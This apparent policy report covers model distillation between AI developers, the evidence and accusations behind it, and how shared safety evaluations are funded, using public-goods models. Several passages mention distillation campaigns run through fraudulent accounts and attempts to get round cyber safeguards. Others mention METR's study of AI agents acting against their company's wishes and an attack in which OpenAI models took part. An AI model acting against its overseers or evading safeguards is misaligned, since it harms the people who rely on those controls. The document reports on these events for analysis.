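Leaders expect rivals to use the papers and weights they release, but followers can also learn from what leaders reveal unintentionally. Epoch's essay gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, several competitors followed within months, some using several times less training compute.

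These spillovers run in both directions. DeepSeek has published methods for saving computing power that larger companies can adopt. China's Ministry of Commerce claims in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that many American companies have also distilled Chinese models, though it names none. Distilling an open-weight model within the terms of its licence uses something the developer chose to share.

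Distilling a closed model is different, because the developer has agreed to sell answers but not to train a competitor. OpenAI's terms generally prohibit customers from using its outputs to build competing models. The distiller may pay for each answer, so it is not always a free-rider in the strict sense, but that price does not cover a share of the cost of training the model. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the American government supports open weights and what it calls legitimate distillation, but accuses Moonshot of covert copying. Breaking a company's terms is not necessarily a crime, and The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* states that distillation itself is not illegal.

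### The accusations and the replies

After DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI accused it of extracting the reasoning of OpenAI's models. In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security. That month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said it was highly confident about who was responsible, and that the three developers' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models.

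In June, Anthropic accused people affiliated with Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign against it so far. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote a former director of a Chinese company's research institute who called the charge an attempt to hold back China's progress. Alibaba had not replied to the newspaper. In July, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. CyberScoop pointed out that he did not explain how the government knew.

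China's Ministry of Commerce replied that there was no evidence for the accusations. It argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones to be the result of copying, and that some already lead the world. The short interval is weaker evidence against copying than the ministry suggests, because copying may start soon after a release. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours.

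In September, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation in an advisory. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither this advisory nor Anthropic's figures quantify how much distillation contributes to China's AI industry. Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that on 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation. OpenAI connected more than 15,000 users with the campaign and linked a core group of them to Moonshot. Moonshot had earlier denied building its models by distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. That article also reports later claims that the two companies copied capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but these claims rest largely on anonymous sources.

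Evidence from sources other than the leaders is more limited but easier to check. For the article in The Straits Times, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. The documents describe researchers using American models to generate answers and code for training smaller Chinese models, and companies selling software that automates the process. This establishes that the practice is common in China, but does not prove the accusations against particular leading developers.

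### How much distillation helps

In a controlled experiment, *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small open-weight model, Llama-3.2-3B, on solutions written by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The relevant baseline is the same model trained only on questions and their final answers, since those can be obtained from other sources.

| Training | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Competition mathematics (MATH) |
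|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Written solutions from a leading model | 51.8–54.8% | 12.1–16.3% |

The leaders' solutions raised the model's score by about 50 percentage points on the easier test but only 1 to 5 on the harder one. A model this small may be unable to learn more from them, so the experiment is a poor guide to how much Moonshot could gain for a model hundreds of times larger.

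When DeepSeek distilled R1 into models from Alibaba's Qwen family, the larger models came closer to R1's performance. R1 solved 79.8 percent of the problems on AIME, a hard mathematics competition. The distilled model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6 percent, and the one with 1.5 billion solved 28.9 percent. In its essay, Epoch guesses from these and other results that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar capability with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. If the reduction were threefold, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would compete as if it had almost a third. The guess rests on a few models and tests, and Epoch presents it as weak.

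Anthropic's counts allow a rough check on whether the alleged campaigns were large enough to matter. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, made such an estimate in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Applied to each developer, his assumption gives:

| Accused developer | Exchanges | Estimated tokens |
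|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion |

For comparison, the Olmo 3 team used about 20 billion tokens of this kind of training data. Lambert concludes that Moonshot and MiniMax collected enough to improve their models meaningfully, but that the effect on DeepSeek would be negligible. He may understate the effect on DeepSeek, since Epoch's essay reports that about 4 billion tokens, close to the top of DeepSeek's range, can be enough to distill R1. But that figure is for teaching one kind of reasoning to a weaker model, and DeepSeek already had a strong model.

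Lambert also argues that distillation is losing importance. In *How distillation is used today*, he explains that developers use a leader's answers mainly early on, to start a model off in a new subject. They then improve it through reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts. The leader's answers cannot replace that stage, which now makes up more of the work. The strongest model is also often not the best teacher. Contrary to the White House, he thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3, because of the timing. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) agrees that ending distillation would not hamper Chinese developers much.

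In *America's Open-Model Paradox*, investors at Sequoia Capital take a different view. They accept that distillation may account for a small part of a Chinese model's total capability, but argue that it covers the expensive last stretch between a good model and one near the frontier. Both views could be right, because even if a follower can get 95 percent of the way by itself, the last 5 percent may determine whether customers consider its model.

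### Whether the leaders share less

The theoretical models predict that a leader may share less when rivals gain too much from what it shares. Meta looks like the best example. It released its Llama models as open weights, and in July 2024 its head, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay in favour of open models, arguing among other things that outside developers would improve Meta's own. But in April 2026 Meta offered Llama's successor, Muse Spark, without public weights. Epoch reported that month that Meta planned to "eventually" release open versions of its new generation, so Meta may be delaying open releases rather than ending them.

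Free-riding by rivals is only one possible reason for keeping a model closed. A company that spends more on each model has more to recover from customers, even if no rival copies it. Muse Spark was also a much better product to sell. It scored 155.1 on Epoch's index, within 3 points of the best model released by then and ahead of every open-weight model. A trailing developer may gain attention and outside help by giving its model away, but those reasons for openness may disappear once it has something customers will pay for.

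Other companies' choices partly fit this explanation. Epoch's essay describes signs that Alibaba, one of the most important open-weight developers, is moving towards closed releases. Baidu instead opened its ERNIE 4.5 model, citing the success of DeepSeek's open release. One firm's openness can therefore lead a rival to share more, and the duopoly models with a fixed spillover do not include this response.

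The effect of distillation is clearer in what companies reveal through their products. Google at first showed users Gemini's reasoning but later hid it, which Lambert attributes to fear of distillation. Some early academic research had relied on that reasoning, so researchers who were not competitors lost a useful resource. Anthropic has said that it built its new safeguards to prevent distillation. It also tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, because distillers had misused them. Small developers that never copied anything may now find it harder to get access.

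Besides relying on secrecy, a leader can distill its own model and sell the cheaper version itself, a strategy that Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026) model in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* Whether this works depends on how cheaply the leader can bring the new version to market. The leaders already sell small models, but they would probably do so even without a threat from distillers, because many customers want a lower price.

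Safety gives leaders a separate reason to restrict releases. A developer that publishes weights cannot withdraw them, monitor their users or prevent someone from removing the safeguards. AISI calls the resulting misuse risk persistent and irreversible for models with strong cyber skills. Holding back such a model also keeps it from competitors, so outsiders cannot tell from the release decision alone whether safety or competition mattered more.

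Disclosure about training has declined too. Epoch's data include an estimate of the computing power used to train GPT-3, released in 2020, and a speculative estimate for GPT-5. They include none for GPT-5.5, but they do include one for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was released a day later. This is only indirect evidence of what OpenAI publishes, because Epoch may not have made an estimate for GPT-5.5 yet.

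None of these changes shows that leaders invest less because others copy them. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. With better protection against copying, leaders might have spent even more, or they might have spent less because competitors would have been further behind and given them less reason to hurry.

### The missing comparison

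Measuring what followers gain from spillovers requires knowing how they would have done without that help. A follower that is four months behind might otherwise have been five months behind, or two years. The same problem affects market share, because usage figures do not show how many customers of a cheap open model would otherwise have paid a leader.

Anthropic's defences against distillation are the closest thing to an experiment on how much distillation matters. The company said early evidence suggested that they had cut the data distillers collected by 90 to 99 percent. If distillation matters a lot, developers that relied on Claude should fall behind those that did not. But IBTimes UK reports that the Chinese developers then turned to OpenAI's models, which would hide much of the effect. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a complete cut-off would be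 a temporary setback. The setback would be worst for independent developers and milder for large technology companies with their own data, which would mean that the weakest firms depend most on the spillover.

Another approach is to compare skills that are easy to distill with skills that are not. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced cyberattacks, so a distiller should learn little about them from Claude. The Decoder suggests that this could explain why Kimi K3 does well on general tests but badly on cyber ones. Yet AISI found that open models' lag in cyber skills had narrowed since 2025, so followers were catching up even where direct copying was hard. Their own research may explain this, or general programming skills learned partly from the leaders' answers.

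Access to chips complicates any such comparison. The US government said on 16 November 2026 that it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips. If the Chinese developers fall further behind in 2027, the cause could be fewer chips, better protection against distillation, or both. Anthropic argues that the two causes are connected, because large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips.

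## Who pays for shared AI safety evaluations, and who uses them

A safety evaluation tests what harm an AI model could do, for instance by asking it virology questions or letting it attack a simulated computer network. *Shared safety evaluation infrastructure* means the tests, software, data and expert staff used to assess the risks of several developers' models. Governments, charities and the largest developers pay for much of it, and small developers can use some of it for free.

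### What a second developer can reuse

How much a small developer saves depends on which part of an evaluation it needs.

| Part | What it involves | Extra cost when a second developer uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Test design | Deciding which dangers to look for and what counts as a failure | Low if the two models have similar uses and languages |
| Data | Questions, tasks and model answers | Low, although questions lose value as they leak |
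| Software | Programs that run the tests and record the scores | Close to zero |
| Computing | Running the tested model, and often other models that grade it | The full cost again for each model |
| Expert staff | People who probe a model and interpret the results | High, because each model needs its own examination |
| Access to the model | Permission and technical means to test it, sometimes before release | Not transferable, because each developer has to grant its own |

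Software is the clearest case of cheap reuse. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for their developers, dropped its own testing framework after trying Inspect, the UK government's free one, for three months. Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build, according to *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* (UK AI Security Institute, June 2026).

AISI released the playbook because evaluators need more than software. They also need a safe place to run untrusted code, a way to track and pay for calls to other companies' models, and enough computing power to host the largest open-weight models. AISI observes that most teams build all this from scratch and rarely document it. The playbook explains how to build it and links to free code where that exists, but each user still has to supply the machines and staff.

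Staff are also scarce, so an expert who spends a month testing one company's model is not available to another during that time. Elizabeth Barnes of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, writes in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that fundraising limits METR's hiring to some degree, especially given what AI companies pay.

Suppose two kinds of evaluation would each cost a developer working alone $1 million for one model. An automated set of questions costs $950,000 to build and $50,000 to run on each model. An expert investigation requires $200,000 of general preparation and $800,000 of work on each model. If ten developers split the preparation equally, each pays $145,000 for the automated test and $820,000 for the expert investigation. A free-rider that contributes nothing to the preparation still pays $50,000 for the automated test or $800,000 for the expert investigation,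 so free-riding saves a small developer most of the cost of the first but little of the cost of the second.

METR's 2026 investigation of an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which OpenAI's models had taken part, gives an idea of the computing costs. The investigation used about $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided for free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news report on the website of the California senator Jerry McNerney. The credits probably cost OpenAI less, since the figure presumably reflects what a customer would pay. Investigating an incident is also a larger job than running a routine test.

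Anyone with enough computing power can test an open-weight model without asking the developer, as AISI did when it measured the cyberattack skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The British government paid for those tests, and the two Chinese developers could read the results for free. But outsiders can usually start testing only after the release, when the developer can no longer withdraw the weights.

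### Free tools and the developers that use them

The Inspect software has been free since May 2024, and over 240 people have contributed to it. A companion collection offers more than 200 ready-made evaluations that run on any model. AISI does not give a separate budget for Inspect in its account. Its £27 million Alignment Project, which pools money from several partners, funds research on making AI systems behave as intended, so that figure does not measure spending on evaluations.

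The users AISI names are mostly other evaluators. Besides Apollo, they include METR, which has built its own testing platform on Inspect, and government institutions in other countries. This fits the software's original purpose. When the institute released Inspect, its chair, Ian Hogarth, hoped that safety institutes, research organisations and academics would build on it, as UKAuthority reported in *AI Safety Institute launches evaluations platform*. AISI also mentions companies but does not name any small model developer. The number of contributors does not show whether small developers use Inspect, because a contributor may work for a large developer, a university or nobody at all. The number of downloads does not show this either, since one company's automated systems can download the same software thousands of times.

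What small developers publish about their own models is better evidence. The Apertus team published its results on tests from outside researchers, which shows that a developer with modest resources can use shared tests. However, Apertus is a public research project, and so has more reason to publish its scores than a start-up does.

Companies also give evaluation tools away, as Anthropic does with Petri, but a Petri user still has to pay for the models that conduct and grade the test conversations.

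AILuminate, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, grades how models respond to hazardous requests. MLCommons publishes some practice prompts but keeps the prompts for official grades secret so that developers cannot train their models to pass. A small developer can use the practice prompts on its own, but it needs the consortium's cooperation to get an official grade.

Developers may not use even a free safety test if customers do not reward safety. Askell and colleagues point out that buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex AI system is, so they cannot adjust what they are willing to pay for it. A published grade from a respected test could help buyers judge, but a small developer that expects a poor grade may prefer to publish nothing.

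### What the largest developers pay for together

The Frontier Model Forum is the main body through which large AI companies cooperate on safety. Its board has representatives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Members' fees fund the Forum, as it explains in *Our mission*. Its revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). Programmes took no more than 61 percent of its spending in either year, so its own programmes cost less than $2 million a year unless it spent more than it received.

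Some of the Forum's work is open to everyone, including its guides to designing and carrying out safety evaluations. Other work is only for members, who agreed in March 2025 to tell each other about weaknesses in their models, threats from attackers and newly discovered dangerous capabilities. Non-members do not receive this information, so they cannot free-ride on it. To join the Forum, a company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop or deploy the most advanced models at scale. A small developer that uses the public guides is free-riding on them, but it could not join and pay its share even if it wanted to.

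Apart from competition, the members have a reason to keep some results private, because a detailed account of which biology questions a model can answer could help someone misuse it. The Forum has proposed three levels of disclosure for biological tests, with some information made public, some shared only with trusted experts and some kept inside the company. A small developer without contacts among those experts would see only the public information.

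The AI Safety Fund pays outside researchers and is separate from the Forum's ordinary budget. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in 2023 with philanthropic donors. It gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round. In its second, in November 2025, it gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients, whom the Forum chose from over 100 proposals. The Forum gives the fund's size as $12 million in its annual report and as more than $10 million on the fund's own page, so probably no more than about $3 million remained after the two rounds. The Forum plans to spend the rest on narrow research projects that address urgent obstacles.

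Amazon and Meta are not among the fund's listed supporters, so they look like free-riders on this one investment, although both are members of the Forum. The Forum has managed the fund since the previous manager announced its own closure in 2025.

The fund's best-known product is the Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It has 322 questions, many with photographs, about practical problems in virus research. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can use the questions, so a small developer can benefit from a test that its largest competitors helped to pay for. A developer with no safety team to apply for access may find this harder. Another grant paid for about 1,000 prompts about dangerous bacteria. At the end of 2025, these were still awaiting a review of whether releasing them would be dangerous.

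The sums are tiny compared with the companies' resources. At its August 2026 rate of sales, Anthropic alone would take in $12 million in less than two hours, which suggests that cost is not what keeps the fund small. One possible explanation, from the models of common goods, is that firms of similar size each leave much of the work to the others. The companies spend more on testing their own models, but the fund's grants don't show how much.

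### Evaluators that live on donations, and evaluators that charge

METR does not accept funding from AI companies. According to *About METR*, it is funded mainly by donations from foundations and individuals, and it also receives money from AISI and from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR names its main donors but gives no total. It said in an earlier announcement, *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), that it would use a large grant partly to help companies, governments and researchers test how well AI systems act on their own.

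So far, the companies that METR names as partners are all large: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Four of them also took part in a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents used inside a company might act against its wishes, according to METR's *Why donate?*. METR's partners are large because its purpose is to study the most advanced AI agents, so it has little reason to spend time on a small developer whose models are well behind the frontier.

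METR acknowledges limits to its independence. The companies give it large amounts of free access to their models for research and evaluations. The $400,000 of credits in the Hugging Face investigation equals the average grant from the AI Safety Fund, so an evaluator paying for its own access could spend a whole grant on one such case. METR says it cannot accept donations from employees of leading AI companies. Barnes describes a looser rule in her post, under which METR would accept donations from individual employees who were not senior decision-makers, provided these made up less than half of its funding.

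Apollo, by contrast, generally asks the organisations it works for to pay the market price, according to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses work if the payment depends on the result, and it does not take separate grants or investments from organisations whose models it tests. Staff with a financial interest in a company cannot take part in evaluating it. A small developer could hire Apollo, but it would have to pay like any other client, and sharing does the least to reduce the expensive part of this work.

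### What the law makes companies pay for

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of large AI developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains the law, SB 315, in detail. In September, California passed two laws about auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) contains the text of the first, and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the official summary of the second.

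| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it creates | A yearly outside audit | State recognition for expert auditors | A public register of AI auditors |
| Who has to comply | Developers of the most advanced models with over $500 million in yearly revenue | No developer has to hire an auditor | Anyone who sells or conducts the audits it covers |
| Who pays | The developer pays its auditor, and large developers share the state's administrative costs | A developer that chooses to hire a recognised auditor may pay it market rates | Auditors pay a yearly fee |
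| Main deadline | January 2028 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

Illinois exempts smaller developers from the audit in two ways. The law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the audit applies only if the developer and its affiliates also exceed the revenue threshold. A small laboratory that belongs to a large group can therefore need an audit. A company that grows past the threshold has at least 90 days before the audit requirement applies.

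The audit checks whether a developer follows the law, including the safety plan that the law requires it to publish. It does not produce tests that another company could run. But the developer must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report, which has to describe the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed. A small developer could learn from the redacted copy how a professional audit works, unless the redactions remove the useful parts.

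Small developers may also face higher prices. The law firm Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify as auditors at first, because accountants often lack knowledge of AI safety and safety researchers often lack auditing experience. If the largest companies hire most of the qualified people, other developers will find it harder to get help. The penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million, no more than 0.2 percent of revenue for any company above the threshold. Penalties may therefore do little to make a reluctant company pay for a thorough audit.

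The Californian laws add costs for auditors but don't require developers to buy anything. The state agency that will run the register estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If 50 auditors registered and their fees had to cover the lower figure, each would owe $100,000 a year and would probably pass some of this on to clients.

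Senator Jerry McNerney's office calls the SB 813 framework voluntary, but developers of any size still have a reason to seek an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court may consider that an audit met the state's standards, though this does not decide the case. Under SB 813, the agency must also let auditors reuse reports prepared for similar requirements where practical, which could spare auditors and their clients some duplicate work.

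Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories that develop the most capable models agree to independent outside evaluations in many cases. Small and medium-sized signatories may ask the EU's AI Office for help with these evaluations, but the code does not guarantee that they will get it.

The newest commitments cover only the largest companies. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised to match this. Later that month, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that includes an external auditor, the Associated Press reported.

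Large developers will therefore spend more on outside scrutiny, mainly of themselves. None of the three American laws requires them to pay for tests that small developers can use. If evaluators publish the methods they develop inside these companies, small developers will also benefit, much as an antidepressant maker's rivals gained from its adverts.

### When the tested company pays

Illinois and California let auditors take money from the companies they examine, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Illinois also bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor that wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient.

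If an evaluator makes a profit of $200,000 a year from one client, keeping that client indefinitely is worth $2 million at a discount rate of 10 percent. A harsh report that raised the chance of losing the client by 20 percentage points would then cost the evaluator $400,000 on average, even with a fixed fee for the report. The pressure to soften findings is weaker if the client is small or the evaluator has reliable income from elsewhere, so audits of the largest developers are the hardest to keep independent.

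An evaluator that is not funded by the developer may still lack access to the model. AISI, a government body, could not check the final safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). AISI had found a problem with the safeguards, which OpenAI claimed to have fixed. OpenAI also said its own external tests had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified serious method of getting round the cyber safeguards. Because AISI could not properly test that version, outsiders must rely on OpenAI's account. In the Hugging Face case, METR also depended on OpenAI for its tools, because it investigated the attack with a model from the same family as those involved.

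### When one supplier serves everyone

When several developers share a supplier, it can fail all of them at once, regardless of who pays for it. Incidents in 2026 during tests run by the evaluation company Irregular suggest this can happen.

Suppose two developers each have a model with a dangerous flaw, and any one test misses such a flaw 10 percent of the time. If they use separate tests that make unrelated mistakes, both flaws go unnoticed in 1 percent of cases. If they share one test that either catches both flaws or misses both, both go unnoticed in 10 percent of cases. The average number of missed flaws is the same either way, but missing both at once is worse if customers and regulators could cope with one faulty model by switching to another.

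Sharing can also reduce the danger if developers share more than one test. If both developers in the example run both tests, each flaw goes unnoticed only 1 percent of the time. The extra cost is small for automated tests, because someone has already built them, but expert investigations require paying for nearly all the work a second time.

Two tests protect less if they depend on the same software. Apollo builds all its new evaluations on Inspect, and METR's testing platform also runs on it. An error in how Inspect scores answers could therefore mislead both organisations, even if they work independently. Because the code is public, outsiders are more likely to find such an error than they would be in a private tool, provided someone takes the time to look.

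## Ways to fund safety evaluations that small developers use

Suppose a suite of safety tests costs 10 to build. A large developer would gain 8 from it, and two small developers would gain 3 each. Together they would gain 14, but no developer would build the suite alone because it costs more than any one of them would gain. If the large developer would instead gain 12, it would build the suite for a net gain of 2, and the small developers would gain 3 each without paying.

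Free-riding does no harm in that case as long as the suite's size is fixed. The tests already exist, extra users cost almost nothing, and charging the small developers would only move money between companies. Free-riding does harm when someone has to decide how large the suite should be. Suppose an extra set of tests costs 4 and is worth 3 to the large developer and 1 to each of two small developers. The tests are worth 5 to the three companies together, but the large developer doesn't add them, even though it can afford to, because it would pay 4 for a benefit of 3. The suite therefore stays too small.

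### Six rules for the same suite

In the following example, the large developer again gains 8, so the suite needs more than one source of money. The example leaves out business stealing.

With *voluntary gifts*, each developer offers what it likes and gets its money back if the offers total less than 10. The large developer might give 6 and the small ones 2 each. This is a Nash equilibrium, because if any of them gave less, the suite would not be funded. All three offering nothing is also a Nash equilibrium, because none can fund the suite alone. The large developer and one small developer could fund the suite without the other, since they gain 11 between them, so each small developer has a reason to wait.

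A consortium that charges *membership fees* can shut out anyone who doesn't pay. If it splits the cost equally, each fee is 3.33, which is more than the suite is worth to a small developer. Both small developers then don't join, the large one refuses to pay the full 10 alone, and nobody gets any tests. Fees that rise with size avoid this. If the large developer pays 6 and each small one pays 2, all three gain by joining.

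A law could impose a *levy*, and who gains depends on whether it taxes revenue or computing. Suppose the large developer has 90 percent of the three developers' revenue but does only 70 percent of their computing. A levy on revenue charges it 9, so it loses 1 even though the three together gain 4. A levy on computing charges it 7 and each small developer 1.5, and all three gain. The large developer loses under a revenue levy whenever its share of revenue exceeds 80 percent, and it then has a reason to lobby against the law.

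*User fees* don't raise the 10 needed if every developer pays the same price. At a price of 3, all three developers buy access and the fees raise 9. At any higher price, only the large developer buys access, and it pays at most 8. A charge for each model tested works better. If the large developer tests six models and the small ones test two each, a fee of 1 per model raises 10.

An outside funder, such as a charity or a government, can offer *matching grants*. If it doubles every gift, the developers have to raise only 5. The large developer would pay that much alone, so it is no longer an equilibrium for all three to offer nothing. Any match above 25 percent has this effect, because 8 plus a quarter of 8 is 10. But the match does not determine who pays. The two small developers could give 2.5 each and let the large one free-ride. Offering the match to only one developer might determine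 who pays, much like the one-sided subsidy that Kim and Kwon propose.

With *public funding*, the government pays 10 and every developer uses the suite. Taxpayers bear the cost, but they may benefit too, because accidents also hurt people who aren't the developers' customers. Askell and colleagues expect companies to spend too little on preventing such harm, so the figure of 14 probably understates what the suite is worth. The government still has to decide whether to build it, and developers that pay nothing have an incentive to exaggerate how much they need it.

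| Rule | Large developer pays | Each small developer pays | Outsiders pay | Does the suite exist? | Are small developers shut out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary gifts | 0, or between 4 and 8 | 0 to 3 | 0 | Perhaps | No |
| Equal membership fees | 0 | 0 | 0 | No | There is nothing to use |
| Membership fees by size | 6 | 2 | 0 | Yes | Only if they don't pay |
| Levy on revenue | 9 | 0.5 | 0 | Yes | No |
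| Levy on computing | 7 | 1.5 | 0 | Yes | No |
| One price for all users | 0 | 0 | 0 | No | There is nothing to use |
| Fee per model tested | 6 | 2 | 0 | Yes | Only if they don't pay |
| One-for-one match | 0 to 5 | 0 to 3 | 5 | Yes | No |
| Public funding | 0 | 0 | 10 | Yes | No |

If the large developer gained 12, either equal membership fees or a single price would fund a suite, but only the large developer would use it. The small developers would miss out on the 6 they could have gained for free and nobody would be better off, so a rule meant to stop free-riding can do more harm than free-riding itself.

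### When public money replaces private money

Suppose the suite costs 10 and a government gives 3 towards it. If the large developer gains 8 from the suite, it wouldn't pay 10 but will pay the remaining 7, so the grant gets the suite built. If it gains 12, it would have paid the full 10 anyway, so the grant saves a rich company 3 at taxpayers' expense without improving the suite.

Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, worked out how far government funding displaces private gifts when contributors can give any amount. A developer has money w, and everyone else has put h into a shared evaluation suite. The developer can divide w + h between money it keeps and the suite, as long as the suite does not fall below h. If the government takes 1 from the developer and spends it on the suite, w falls by 1 and h rises by 1. The sum w + h is unchanged, so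 the developer still wants the same total spent on the suite and cuts its own gift by 1.

Suppose three developers have 12, 9 and 3 to spend, and each developer's payoff is the money it keeps multiplied by the size of the suite. Any developer that gives money does so until the amount it keeps equals the size of the suite. The large developer therefore gives 5 and the medium one gives 2, so the suite has a size of 7. The small developer gives nothing because the 3 it has is already less than 7. The table shows the effects of several policies.

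| Policy | Public money | Voluntary gifts | Size of suite | Payoffs (large, medium, small) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7 | 7 | 49, 49, 21 |
| Tax the large developer 2 and the medium one 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 49, 49, 21 |
| Tax the small developer 1 | 1 | 6.3 | 7.3 | 54, 54, 15 |
| Tax everyone half of their money | 12 | 0 | 12 | 72, 54, 18 |
| Tax the large developer 7 and the medium one 4 | 11 | 0 | 11 | 55, 55, 33 |
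| Pay half of every gift, with taxes in proportion to money | 4.4 | 4.4 | 8.8 | 59, 54, 22 |

The tax of 3 on the two givers changes nothing. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, a review of the result and its extensions, stress that it holds only among people who contribute both before and after the change. Taxing the small developer breaks that condition, so the suite grows. But the givers, who are the small developer's larger rivals, save two thirds of the money it pays by cutting their own contributions.

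The condition also fails when a tax exceeds what someone was giving voluntarily. Andreoni and Bergstrom (1996), in *Do government subsidies increase the private supply of public goods?*, warn against treating this as a technicality, because voluntary gifts usually leave a public good far too small, and a government that wants much more of it has to tax people more than they were giving. In the example, taxing away half of everyone's money leaves no gifts to displace and produces a suite of 12, the size at which the three developers' combined benefit from one more unit equals its cost. The small developer loses because it had been free-riding. In the fifth row, it is exempt from the tax and all three developers gain.

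The effect of a matching grant depends on how the government funds it. Andreoni and Bergstrom compare two schemes. In the first, the government pays a fraction of each gift and raises taxes to cover the cost. Giving becomes cheaper for each contributor because the others share the bill, and the suite grows with the rate of the subsidy. The last row of the table shows an example in which all three developers gain. In the second scheme, the government sets its taxes in advance, pays the same subsidy and spends whatever is left on the suite. If the subsidy is half, a developer that gives 1 gets 0.5 back, but the government then has 0.5 less to spend on the suite. The developer has paid 0.5 for an increase of 0.5, so giving is no cheaper than before. This match has no effect as long as no developer's tax exceeds its original gift.

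A matching fund for AI safety tests needs a real penalty for not giving. If the organiser will spend unclaimed matching funds on the same tests anyway, companies have no more reason to give than they would without the match.

Cash grants to developers can also fail to enlarge the shared test suite. In the example, an outside grant of 3 to either of the two givers enlarges the suite from 7 to 8. The same grant to the small developer leaves the suite at 7, because a developer with 6 still prefers to keep it all. That grant makes the small developer better off, but a funder who wants more shared tests should pay for them directly.

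All of this assumes that contributors care only about the total and know one another's circumstances. Barbieri and Malueg show that when contributors don't know one another's circumstances, public money can reduce gifts by less than its own amount, by the same amount or by more. A developer that learns from building tests, as the open-source contributors in Nagle's study seem to have learned from writing code, would also cut its own work by less than one that cares only about the total.

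### When the least careful developer sets the risk

So far we have assumed that developers' contributions add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, studied two other rules. Only the largest contribution counts under the *best-shot* rule, and only the smallest counts under the *weakest-link* rule, just as a sea wall lets water in at its lowest point. Contributions fall short of what is needed by more under the best-shot rule than when they add up, and by less under the weakest-link rule.

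Designing a safety test is close to a best-shot problem, since one good virology test serves everyone and a worse copy adds nothing. Running the test and fixing what it finds can be a weakest-link problem, because a disaster caused by one badly tested model can hurt the whole industry.

When the least careful developer sets the common level of safety, free-riding on a rival's caution is pointless, because a developer that cuts its own testing lowers that level. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found strong support in laboratory games for the prediction that people free-ride least under this weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule, where the largest contribution sets the level. But a developer may be unable to afford to keep up. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian) shows that, under the weakest-link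 rule, the party with the least to gain relative to its costs determines how reliable the whole system is. If developers differ in their costs, each newcomer raises the chance that one of them will invest very little in safety.

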